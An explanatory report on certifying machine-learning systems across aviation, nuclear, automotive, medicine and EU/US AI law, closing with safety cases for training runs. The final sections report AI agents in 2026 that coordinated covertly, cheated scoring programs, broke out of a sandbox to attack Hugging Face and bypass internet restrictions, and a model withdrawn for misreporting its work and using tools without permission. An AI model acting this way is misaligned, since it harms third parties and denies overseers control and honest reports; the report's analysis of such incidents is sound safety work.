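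This explains how good development practice and a clean record can support each other. But the 90% still needs justification, and no one has measured how often software developed to Level A is free of dangerous faults. Any such figure would describe programs that people wrote line by line to meet requirements, so it couldn't simply be applied to a neural network.

### Weights that trace to no requirement

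A programmer can explain why a line of code compares the altitude with 500 feet, but nobody can explain a single weight in a neural network this way, because training adjusted millions of them together. As Vidot and colleagues note, the trained network is a long mathematical expression that engineers can't trace back to any functional requirement. Engineers also can't fully write down the requirements. No text describes every way a runway can look in every kind of light and weather, so developers use millions of images instead.

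Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. The code that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a single input can exercise every line of it without revealing a mistake in the learned numbers. Suppose training had given the steering network from earlier, with neurons a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), the output y = 1.5a − 2b. Its correction must not exceed 1.2 degrees. A tester tries x = −1 and x = 2, which covers every line of code and switches both neurons off and on. The corrections are 0 and 1 degree, so both tests pass. But at x = 1 the correction is 1.5 degrees, which is over the limit.

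There is nevertheless a way to satisfy DO-178C with a neural network at Level D, the lowest level that has any objectives. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, set it out as follows:

1. The developers train the network before the software process begins, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. The written requirements for the network count as the software's high-level requirements.
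3. The trained network itself counts as the low-level requirements, because it specifies exactly which calculations the code must perform.
4. At Level D, no objectives apply to low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace the weights to anything or review them.
5. The remaining objectives, such as testing against the high-level requirements and keeping track of versions, are achievable with ordinary methods.

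Instead of using the classification in the third step, developers could treat the weights as a data file that the software reads, like a table of settings. Dmitriev and colleagues reject this option because DO-178C would then require developers to verify all behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

The argument follows the text of the standard, but it does not solve the traceability problem. It classifies the weights as low-level requirements, the one category for which Level D has no objectives. That is defensible when a failure has only minor effects, and the network must still pass tests against its written requirements. At Level C, the objectives for low-level requirements apply, so the argument no longer works.

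Collins Aerospace took a similar path in an actual project, developing a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, who can ignore it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that Collins and the FAA chose this function for a Level D trial because little could go wrong. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational domain, the training data and procedure, and test results for the finished model. Collins and the FAA then agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance.

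Such an agreement does not yet approve a product (and Cofer works for Collins). The task is also unusually easy to test. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation, and developers can use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for as many test cases as they like, which nobody can do for camera images.

### Learning assurance at EASA

For more critical functions, EASA wants to supplement the old standard with "learning assurance". This covers the planned work needed to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model meets its requirements. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency proposed shifting the focus of assurance to the data and the learning, and that it saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on samples also performs well on unseen data.

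Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, summarise advice from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean on a network that detects runways. It recommends verifying three things separately:

- Data: engineers can trace each image to its source, and together the images cover the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.
- Learning process: training settles on a result, and repeating it gives a similar one.
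- Inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft: it performs as required on the actual hardware.

Each check can catch something that the others miss. Training can be perfectly repeatable even when the data set has no examples of rain, and a good network can lose accuracy when engineers convert it for a small onboard computer. Repeatability is the weakest evidence of safety of the three. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty image classifiers with a procedure that was highly repeatable when judged on ordinary images, but not on pixelated ones.

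EASA also wants developers to quantify how well a model generalises. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect them to do this by combining extensive tests with theory. Theoretical bounds for large networks are still loose, so most of the evidence will have to come from testing on separate data.

#### How much to trust the training tools

EASA's guidance lets developers choose how far they rely on the training procedure. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers who want to claim that the procedure reliably produces safe models should have the training tools, such as the computers and software libraries, formally qualified. The preferred approach is to rely on those tools as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed model. Developers then don't need to prove that the training software was free of errors, because tests of the fixed model would also cover any effects of those errors that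 appear in the tested conditions.

The training history is still relevant. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Gariel and colleagues, who worked for the aircraft company Xwing, likewise want a record of the training code, the initial weights, the data and the software that runs the model. They also say the final test data should ideally come from an independent party, and at least from different flights than the training data.

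The FAA gives more weight to the product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it is concerned about a planned international standard because the draft emphasises development processes over evaluating the deployed system. The FAA expects developers to state requirements for, among other things, the trained model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the operational domain, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

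#### Where the rules stand

That standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. The joint committee drafting it, from EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE International, has worked on machine learning in aviation since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target date of June 2026. The committee missed that date, and in October 2026 its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

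The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed, and only functions up to Level C. EASA has set similar limits for its first approvals. These limits exclude any network whose failure could by itself cause a crash, however good its test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA won't lower the requirements for a network merely because it is part of a larger system.

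EASA's own rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal for detailed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), is meant to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

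In June 2026, EASA also released draft technical guidance that for the first time covers reinforcement learning and systems that may operate without a human in control. EASA describes it as the last such paper planned under its current roadmap.

Until the rules are final, authorities can set special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules don't cover. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* takes this approach because the regulator considers existing specifications inadequate for machine learning. According to the pilots' association AOPA, no authority had certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation as of October 2025.

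### Why nuclear regulators want two kinds of evidence

The FAA and the committee disagree about emphasis, but some regulators expect both kinds of evidence. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, expects two separate sets for software that a reactor's safety depends on. The first, "production excellence", covers the supplier's work, including good design practice, quality management and tests of every function. For the second, "independent confidence-building measures", a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software and the testing. If production excellence falls short, the operator has to compensate for the specific weakness, even if the independent team's results are good.

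Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that opened in 1995, has a computer-based protection system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Independent analysts checked the system's source code mathematically. They also compared the binary code in the memory chips with the source, much as in translation validation.

The system was allowed to fail in at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies, partly because the station had a second protection system based on different technology. This target was modest enough to test. By the zero-failure bound, 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure are enough to show with 99% confidence that the system meets it, provided that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

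Passing the tests is not enough if the production process is poor. In the earlier example, only one candidate network in a hundred was good, and most of the networks that passed the final test were bad. If better training makes half of the candidates good, the same test lets through 50 good networks and two or three bad ones, so fewer than 5% of those that pass are bad.

For a neural network, production excellence would depend on the quality of the data, the training code and the developer's own tests. An independent team could run new tests on the trained network, but it couldn't read the network as the analysts read the source code at Sizewell, so the team's evidence would be more limited unless the network were small enough for a formal proof.

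### AMLAS and the chain from hazard to model

A regulator that asks for both kinds of evidence still needs a way to connect them. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide one. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component, and it was the method behind the safety case for SMIRK. It has six stages:

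1. Define what the component has to do for the whole system to be safe.
2. Translate this into requirements for the model.
3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the model against its requirements.
6. Integrate the model into the system and test the result.

Each stage produces part of the argument as well as the evidence for it. If the model fails in the fifth stage, the engineers may have to go back to the data or even to the requirements.

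In the second stage, engineers turn a safety goal into something they can measure. Hawkins and colleagues start from the requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The model draws a rectangle around each person it detects, so they require each rectangle to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian. A tester can check this on every image. But if 10% is too generous for safe braking, the car can still hit somebody when the model meets its requirement, so the engineers also have to justify the figure.

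In AMLAS, safety requirements have meaning only for a particular system and setting. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict which intensive-care patients will die of COVID-19. These models are very sensitive to hospitals' rules for admitting patients to intensive care, which change with the number of free beds. A model verified at one hospital may therefore fail at another, or at the same hospital in a busier month.

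Hawkins and colleagues also allow lighter requirements on the model if a conventional component provides a backup. The shuttle's radar is such a backup if it fails independently of the network. The method doesn't check whether the requirements for the whole system are right, so the safety case for the machine-learning component has to state the assumption that they are, and the safety case for the whole system has to support it.

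### Automated driving under UN rules

Most countries that approve new types of car before sale follow regulations agreed at the United Nations. The forum responsible for these regulations, WP.29, has developed one for automated driving systems that combines four kinds of evidence. An authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, reviews the vehicle's safety case, and has the vehicle tested on tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems.

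WP.29 scheduled the regulation for adoption in June 2026. Its earlier regulation on automated lane keeping entered into force in January 2021, seven months after adoption. At the same pace, the new regulation would enter into force in January 2027 if adopted on schedule.

The audit covers the organisation and provides little evidence about any particular vehicle, while the road tests cover a particular version but only for a limited number of miles. The safety case must include reasons why the two together are enough. Monitoring after release can then show whether the safety case's claims about how people and other vehicles behave around the system were correct, which no test before release can fully establish.

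In the shuttle example, monitoring could quickly expose a wrong assumption. Suppose the company runs 1,000 buses and has assumed that the radar fails in 1% of the cases in which the network misses a pedestrian, when the true share is 20%. The buses encounter about 10,000 crossings a day that require braking, and the network misses the pedestrian in ten of them. The company would therefore expect the network and the radar to fail together about once every ten days, but this happens about twice a day. In 99 out of 100 such cases, the pedestrian can still get out of the way. If the buses record these near misses, the error becomes obvious within a week, probably before anybody has been hit. A company that counted only collisions would see about seven a year instead of the expected 0.4 and might need months to notice the error.

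Since 2021, a separate UN regulation on software updates, No. 156, has required vehicle manufacturers to have an approved system for managing updates and to assess whether an update affects anything that the vehicle's approval covered. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. Aviation similarly distinguishes minor changes, which an approved organisation may handle itself, from changes to the certified design.

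### Medicines that depend on their manufacturing process

Engineers in all these industries can at least describe the product they are certifying, but makers of biological medicines, such as vaccines and antibodies, often couldn't. These medicines come from living organisms and consist of large, complicated molecules, usually in slightly different versions. For much of the 20th century, laboratory methods could not fully determine what was in a vial, and a small change in how the cells were grown could alter the medicine unnoticed. Regulators therefore had to rely heavily on control of the manufacturing process, which people in the industry summed up as "the process is the product".

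US law took this approach after 13 children died in St. Louis in 1901 from a diphtheria treatment contaminated with tetanus. From 1902, manufacturers needed a licence and had to accept inspections. Later, they needed separate licences for the product and the establishment that made it. In 1996, after laboratory methods had improved, the FDA dropped the establishment licence for many biotechnology products. It also explained how a manufacturer could change its process without repeating all the clinical trials, by showing that the medicine was comparable before and after the change. An international guideline, ICH Q5E, set out the same principle in 2004. The two versions must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and any differences must not make the medicine less safe or effective.

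An established process can reduce the testing that each new product needs. Flu vaccine manufacturers, for example, change the virus strains almost every year, but in the US they normally don't need new clinical trials each time. The manufacturing process stays the same, and the new vaccine still has to pass laboratory tests. This is similar to retraining a model on new data while keeping the training procedure and final test fixed.

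Scaling up a process can have less predictable results. Genzyme had US approval to make Myozyme, a treatment for a rare muscle disease, in 160-litre tanks. When it moved production to 2,000-litre tanks, the FDA decided in 2008 that the sugars attached to the protein had changed too much for the drug to count as the same product. The FDA approved the new version separately in 2010 as Lumizyme. Developers of frontier models also scale up earlier training procedures, and they have less reason than a drug manufacturer to expect the same product, because they usually want the larger model to be more capable.

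Comparability tests can also miss a rare harm. In 1998, the manufacturer of Eprex, a medicine that stimulates the production of red blood cells, replaced a stabilising ingredient. Some patients then developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. Charles Bennett and colleagues estimated in 2004 that this happened about 18 times per 100,000 patient-years with the new formulation and 6 times with the old one. Even at the higher rate, a trial would need almost 17,000 patient-years for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. Doctors discovered the problem only after the medicine was in wide use.

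The comparison with AI does not fully hold. Better instruments allowed drug regulators to rely less on the process, because knowing a molecule's structure helps to predict what it will do in the body. Developers already know the exact value of every weight in a neural network, but they can predict little from this about how the network will behave. To predict more, they would need a better understanding of how weights produce behaviour, rather than more precise measurements.

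The other difference, which favours AI, is that a developer can copy the tested weights exactly, as often as it likes. Patients use up the drug batches tested in clinical trials, so every later patient depends on the manufacturing process giving the same result again. A developer depends on its training procedure in this way only if it wants to release a new model with less testing than the old one received.

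## What AI laws attach their duties to

Lawmakers who regulate AI have to decide what the product is, whereas drug regulators know which product they approved and can ask whether it is still the same after a manufacturing change. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Its article on scope, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists them separately. Three US states have instead placed most duties on the companies that develop frontier models.

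### Systems and models in the EU

The strictest rules for AI systems depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider supplies it. The provider is usually the company that sells the system under its own name. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an independent assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. It is also normally high-risk if its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control data quality, document the system, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust. The same language model is part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants but usually not when it recommends films.

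The duties for general-purpose models apply whatever the model's purpose. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights reaches this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

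| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce these duties, including with fines | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems on the list of purposes | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

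### What a conformity assessment examines

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the requirements. The assessment covers both how the provider works, through its quality management system, and the particular system, through its technical documentation. The quality management system consists of the provider's written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and changes. The technical documentation describes the system and includes its test results.

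For every listed area except biometrics, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a government. If the assessor isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model and its weights.

AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment the product already needs, with the AI requirements added. The European Union amended this rule in 2026 so that assessors must also examine the quality management system. A provider with a good quality management system must therefore still show that the particular AI system complies, much as an approved aircraft designer still needs a type certificate. But for most systems on the list, nobody outside the company has to check the quality management system or the AI system's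 compliance before the AI system goes on sale.

### When an update creates a new system

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change after the system goes on sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment under Article 43(4). For systems that continue to learn in use, the European Commission's *Article 43* excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment. These are much like the changes in an FDA-approved plan.

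CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition to software that ranks job applicants for a retailer. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. Other cases are less clear:

- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy across demographic groups.
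- The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a menu that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

Whether a change to an AI system requires a new assessment depends largely on what the initial assessment covered. A provider can avoid later assessments by describing a wide range of future changes in advance, but those changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A plan to retrain every year doesn't by itself show that the retrained models will be safe.

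Under EU guidance on product rules, a provider also doesn't have to repeat tests for aspects that a modification doesn't affect. Engineers can often identify those aspects in a machine, but they often can't in a neural network, as the fine-tuning of GPT-4o on insecure code showed.

Many small updates can also add up to a large one. CERRE suggests regulators could periodically check for this, although it warns of the extra burden. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

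A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the high-risk duties apply can keep selling units of the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design, which gives it a reason not to improve the product.

### When modifying a model brings new duties

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the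 threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

What happens below the limit is less clear. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case-by-case assessment in which the one-third rule creates only a presumption. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only if they exceed a third. A small amount of fine-tuning with large effects could therefore make the modifier a provider under the first reading but not the second.

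A new provider's duties normally cover only its own changes to the model. But anyone who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that anything the original provider does to develop a model after its large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle. The same fine-tuning can therefore create a legally new model if a customer does it, but not if the original provider does. This makes sense as a rule about who has duties, since the original provider already has them, but it doesn't show whether tests of the earlier weights still apply.

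### A hospital fine-tunes a purchased model

Suppose a hospital buys a language model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of its own records. The original training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and the fine-tuning about 4.2 × 10^19, or 1/150,000 as much. The fine-tuning would have to use 50,000 times as much computation to reach the one-third limit, so the hospital almost certainly doesn't become the model's provider.

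Its duties for the system depend on the use. If doctors use the model to draft discharge letters, the system is normally not high-risk. If the hospital uses the same weights to sort emergency patients by urgency, that purpose is on the list. The hospital then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs a conformity assessment. (If the software is also a medical device, the hospital follows the procedure for medical devices.)

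The hospital could instead buy a finished triage system that has already passed an assessment. If the hospital then fine-tunes that system in a way the vendor hadn't planned, the change could count as a substantial modification. If so, the hospital replaces the vendor as provider of the modified system. Under the 2026 amendments, the vendor must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the hospital access for testing.

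A vendor of an ordinary AI assistant can avoid this duty to cooperate by clearly stating that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A hospital that turned it into a triage system anyway would have to assess that system without the vendor's help, and would probably lack much of the evidence it needs.

The rules for systems rightly distinguish between triage and discharge letters, but they leave a gap when fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour unexpectedly. A discharge letter with the wrong dose can also hurt a patient, yet neither the compute test nor the high-risk rules would require the hospital to test the fine-tuned model before using it for letters.

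### A supplier updates the model beneath a certified product

Suppose a company sells assessed triage software that relies on another firm's language model, and the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. The supplier remains responsible for its model, and the software company is responsible for the triage system. If the system's initial assessment allowed for new versions that pass specified tests, a version that passes them doesn't require a new assessment. An update that wasn't covered by the initial assessment probably does require one if it affects accuracy or robustness.

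The company can decide this only if it knows about the update. The Act requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that the supplier will provide, but CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of modifications. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give advance notice and keep the old version available while the software company tests the new one.

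An update can also affect products from other vendors. In another of CERRE's examples, system A estimates each patient's surgical risk. After the operation, system C monitors the patient's vital signs and raises the alarm sooner for patients A rated high-risk. The maker of A then releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. On its own, the update is probably not a substantial modification.

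Suppose A used to rate 200 of 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates only 150 as high-risk. At least 50 patients then have looser alarm limits than before, although nobody has changed C. This may be harmless if A had overestimated their risk, but C's maker tested its alarms with the old estimates. If a system includes everything its safety argument relies on, A's estimates are part of C's system, and C needs to be tested again. CERRE considers it unresolved how the Act applies to such combinations and who is responsible for them.

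### Evidence from similar models

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet their duties for models. It is voluntary, and following it doesn't give a provider a legal presumption of compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, an attempt to align its practices with the code and with California's law.

For each systemic risk, the code's safety and security chapter lets a developer rely partly on evidence about an earlier model that qualifies as a "safe reference model". To qualify, the earlier model must have either passed the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the code was published. The developer must also know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

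The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if three conditions hold:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks of capability, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

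If all three hold, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, and some other requirements are simplified too. This works best for claims that a model lacks some ability. If an earlier model couldn't help a novice make a biological weapon, and the new one is no better at biology, the new one probably can't either.

The code offers weaker support if the earlier model was safe because it behaved well. Two equally capable models can behave very differently, and capability benchmarks won't reveal this. The third condition mentions behaviour, but it requires only that the developer knows of no dangerous difference, so a developer who hasn't looked for one may still meet it. Allowing older models as references is another weakness, because some never had the full assessment.

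### Developers' duties in three US states

The main duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; main framework duties from 2028 |
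| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The framework describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines these as certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also follow its framework.

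Some of these duties concern particular models. In Illinois, a developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of the model's catastrophic risks in the report. The developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, whereas the AI Act defines substantial modification for high-risk systems. None of the three states requires an authority to approve a model before its release.

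The Illinois definition counts computation for later fine-tuning together with the original training run, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting training into stages. It is less clear whether a company that only fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. The answer could matter to a large hospital group, which can easily have revenue above $500 million.

### What an audit of a developer can establish

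Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The statute requires an audit of whether the developer complies with the section on frameworks, reports and related duties. This is narrower than the "safety audits of covered AI systems" that the governor's office described, according to MeriTalk.

The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer "has substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the rules. The developer publishes the report but may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.

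Such an audit can still produce evidence about a particular model, because developers must follow their frameworks. Suppose a company's framework requires it to withhold any model that correctly answers more than 5% of a set of dangerous biology questions. The auditor can check that the company ran the test on the same weights it released and that the result was 4%. The records may also show how many earlier candidates failed, which a tester has to know before applying the zero-failure bound.

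A company can fully comply with an inadequate framework, so the audit can't establish that 5% is a safe limit, that the questions cover the most dangerous knowledge or that the model didn't recognise the test. It also provides no evidence about the hospital that later connects the model to its patient records.

Auditors may also miss violations, since they can rarely check everything. Suppose a developer released 40 model versions in a year and skipped a required test for four of them. If the auditor checks ten versions at random, there is a 30% chance that it picks none of those four. Because the audit is annual, a model released just after one audit could also be in use for almost a year before the next.

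### The case for and against compute thresholds

The EU and the three states use training computation to decide which developers need closer attention. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend this use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More computation has generally produced more capable models, and developers can estimate the amount before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. A high threshold also spares small companies, because training above it is expensive. Heim and Koessler recommend using computation as a first filter, then testing the model to decide which precautions it needs.

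The rule is also easy to apply. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson called the criterion for general-purpose models fairly straightforward. At the time, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations and another 126 that might have been.

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let smaller models match older, larger ones. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that pace, matching a model trained with 10^25 operations would take an eighth as many operations two years later,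 and the new model would fall below the EU's limit. A specialised model for designing proteins could be dangerous with far less computation. Training computation also doesn't measure what a model gains from tools or from more time to reason about each answer.

The EU can partly correct for this, because the Commission may change the threshold and designate individual models below it. The states' limit is fixed at 10^26 operations, so they would have to pass new legislation to change it if it becomes outdated. Despite these objections, computation can still serve as a first filter, since any rule that applies before training has to rely on something measurable at that point.

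These problems are more serious for the EU's one-third rule, which uses the amount of computation to judge how much a modification has changed a model. The model already exists at that point, so the modifier can test it before and after the change. A better rule would keep the compute limit but add a short set of behavioural tests for smaller modifications, with a fuller assessment if the results change markedly. The tests would miss some changes, but they might catch a model that a little fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned.

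## Safety cases for training runs

Most of the approvals described so far are needed when someone sells, releases or updates a product. In 2026, OpenAI's models caused harm while the company was still training and testing them. OpenAI then proposed that developers should have to write a safety case before starting or continuing a large training run.

### Run safety and result safety

A safety case for a training run can support two claims that are easily confused. Run safety is the claim that the run does no more than a stated amount of harm while it is under way. Result safety is the claim that the model it produces will be safe when people use it.

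For a long time, nobody needed to argue that a training run was safe, because training a program to classify photographs, for example, only involves reading files and adjusting numbers. By contrast, an agent trained by reinforcement learning (RL) acts during training. It attempts a task, a grading program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to write software or find security holes, each attempt involves running code and using tools, often on computers connected to others.

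Such a run has nearly all the parts of a deployed system, including tools, safeguards, a network and staff who monitor it. The main difference is that the weights keep changing. A guarantee has to treat the run as a system in use, because an agent that can reach the internet can damage somebody's server even if its task is only an exercise. Buhl and colleagues count training as development and use "deployment" only for releasing a system to users or applying it to real-world tasks, so an RL run on practice tasks is not a deployment by their definition.

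Training produces successive versions of the model, m₀, m₁, …, m_T, called checkpoints when the developer saves them. Run safety limits the total harm that all these versions do in the surroundings of the run. Result safety concerns only m_T, in surroundings it may never have encountered. Neither implies the other, because a perfectly sealed run can produce a model that deceives its users, and a model that breaks into another company's computers during the run can behave well after further training.

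A developer can test m_T once it exists, but has to argue for run safety before the run, when most of the versions that could do harm have not been trained yet. Suppose a run will consist of ten million attempts, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance that the model escapes onto the internet during any of them. If escapes are independent, the probability of escape per attempt can be at most about 5 in a billion. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 580 million attempts without an escape, 58 times as many as in the whole run. The result would also hold only for the version that made those attempts.

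The safety of a training run therefore has to depend mostly on things that stay the same while the weights change, such as the model's containment and the limits on what it can access. The daily lending limit on the bank's model works the same way.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security holes. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

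About 1,200 agents nevertheless found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, as Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. Many of them believed that their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to cheat the scoring program. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process the platform's data sets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives these figures and adds that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. It told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI said that none of its own customer data was affected.

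This was an evaluation, but the behaviour had started in training. According to Shivam, agents left notes for one another during training runs in May.

The incident also shows why the calculation with ten million independent attempts is too optimistic. Two staff at the research organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated it independently, and METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). More than 50 agents found the main message board within hours of another agent setting it up. Once agents can share what they discover, one successful attempt can become hundreds, so a safety case can no longer multiply the risk of a single attempt by the number of attempts.

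OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails the company uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The models were therefore supervised less closely inside the company than they would have been with customers. One would expect the opposite if models were dangerous in deployment but harmless in training.

### Two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI responded by halting all use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then let individual workloads resume as it secured them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in RL training of the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned RL run was still on hold at publication. The company gave no total for the "great cost and delays to frontier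 research", but said its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past internet access restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Users' images leaked as a result, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek technology site Infocom. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. At the end of November, TechCrunch was still asking the company whether the pause had ended.

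Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi's commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to the same interview. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused.

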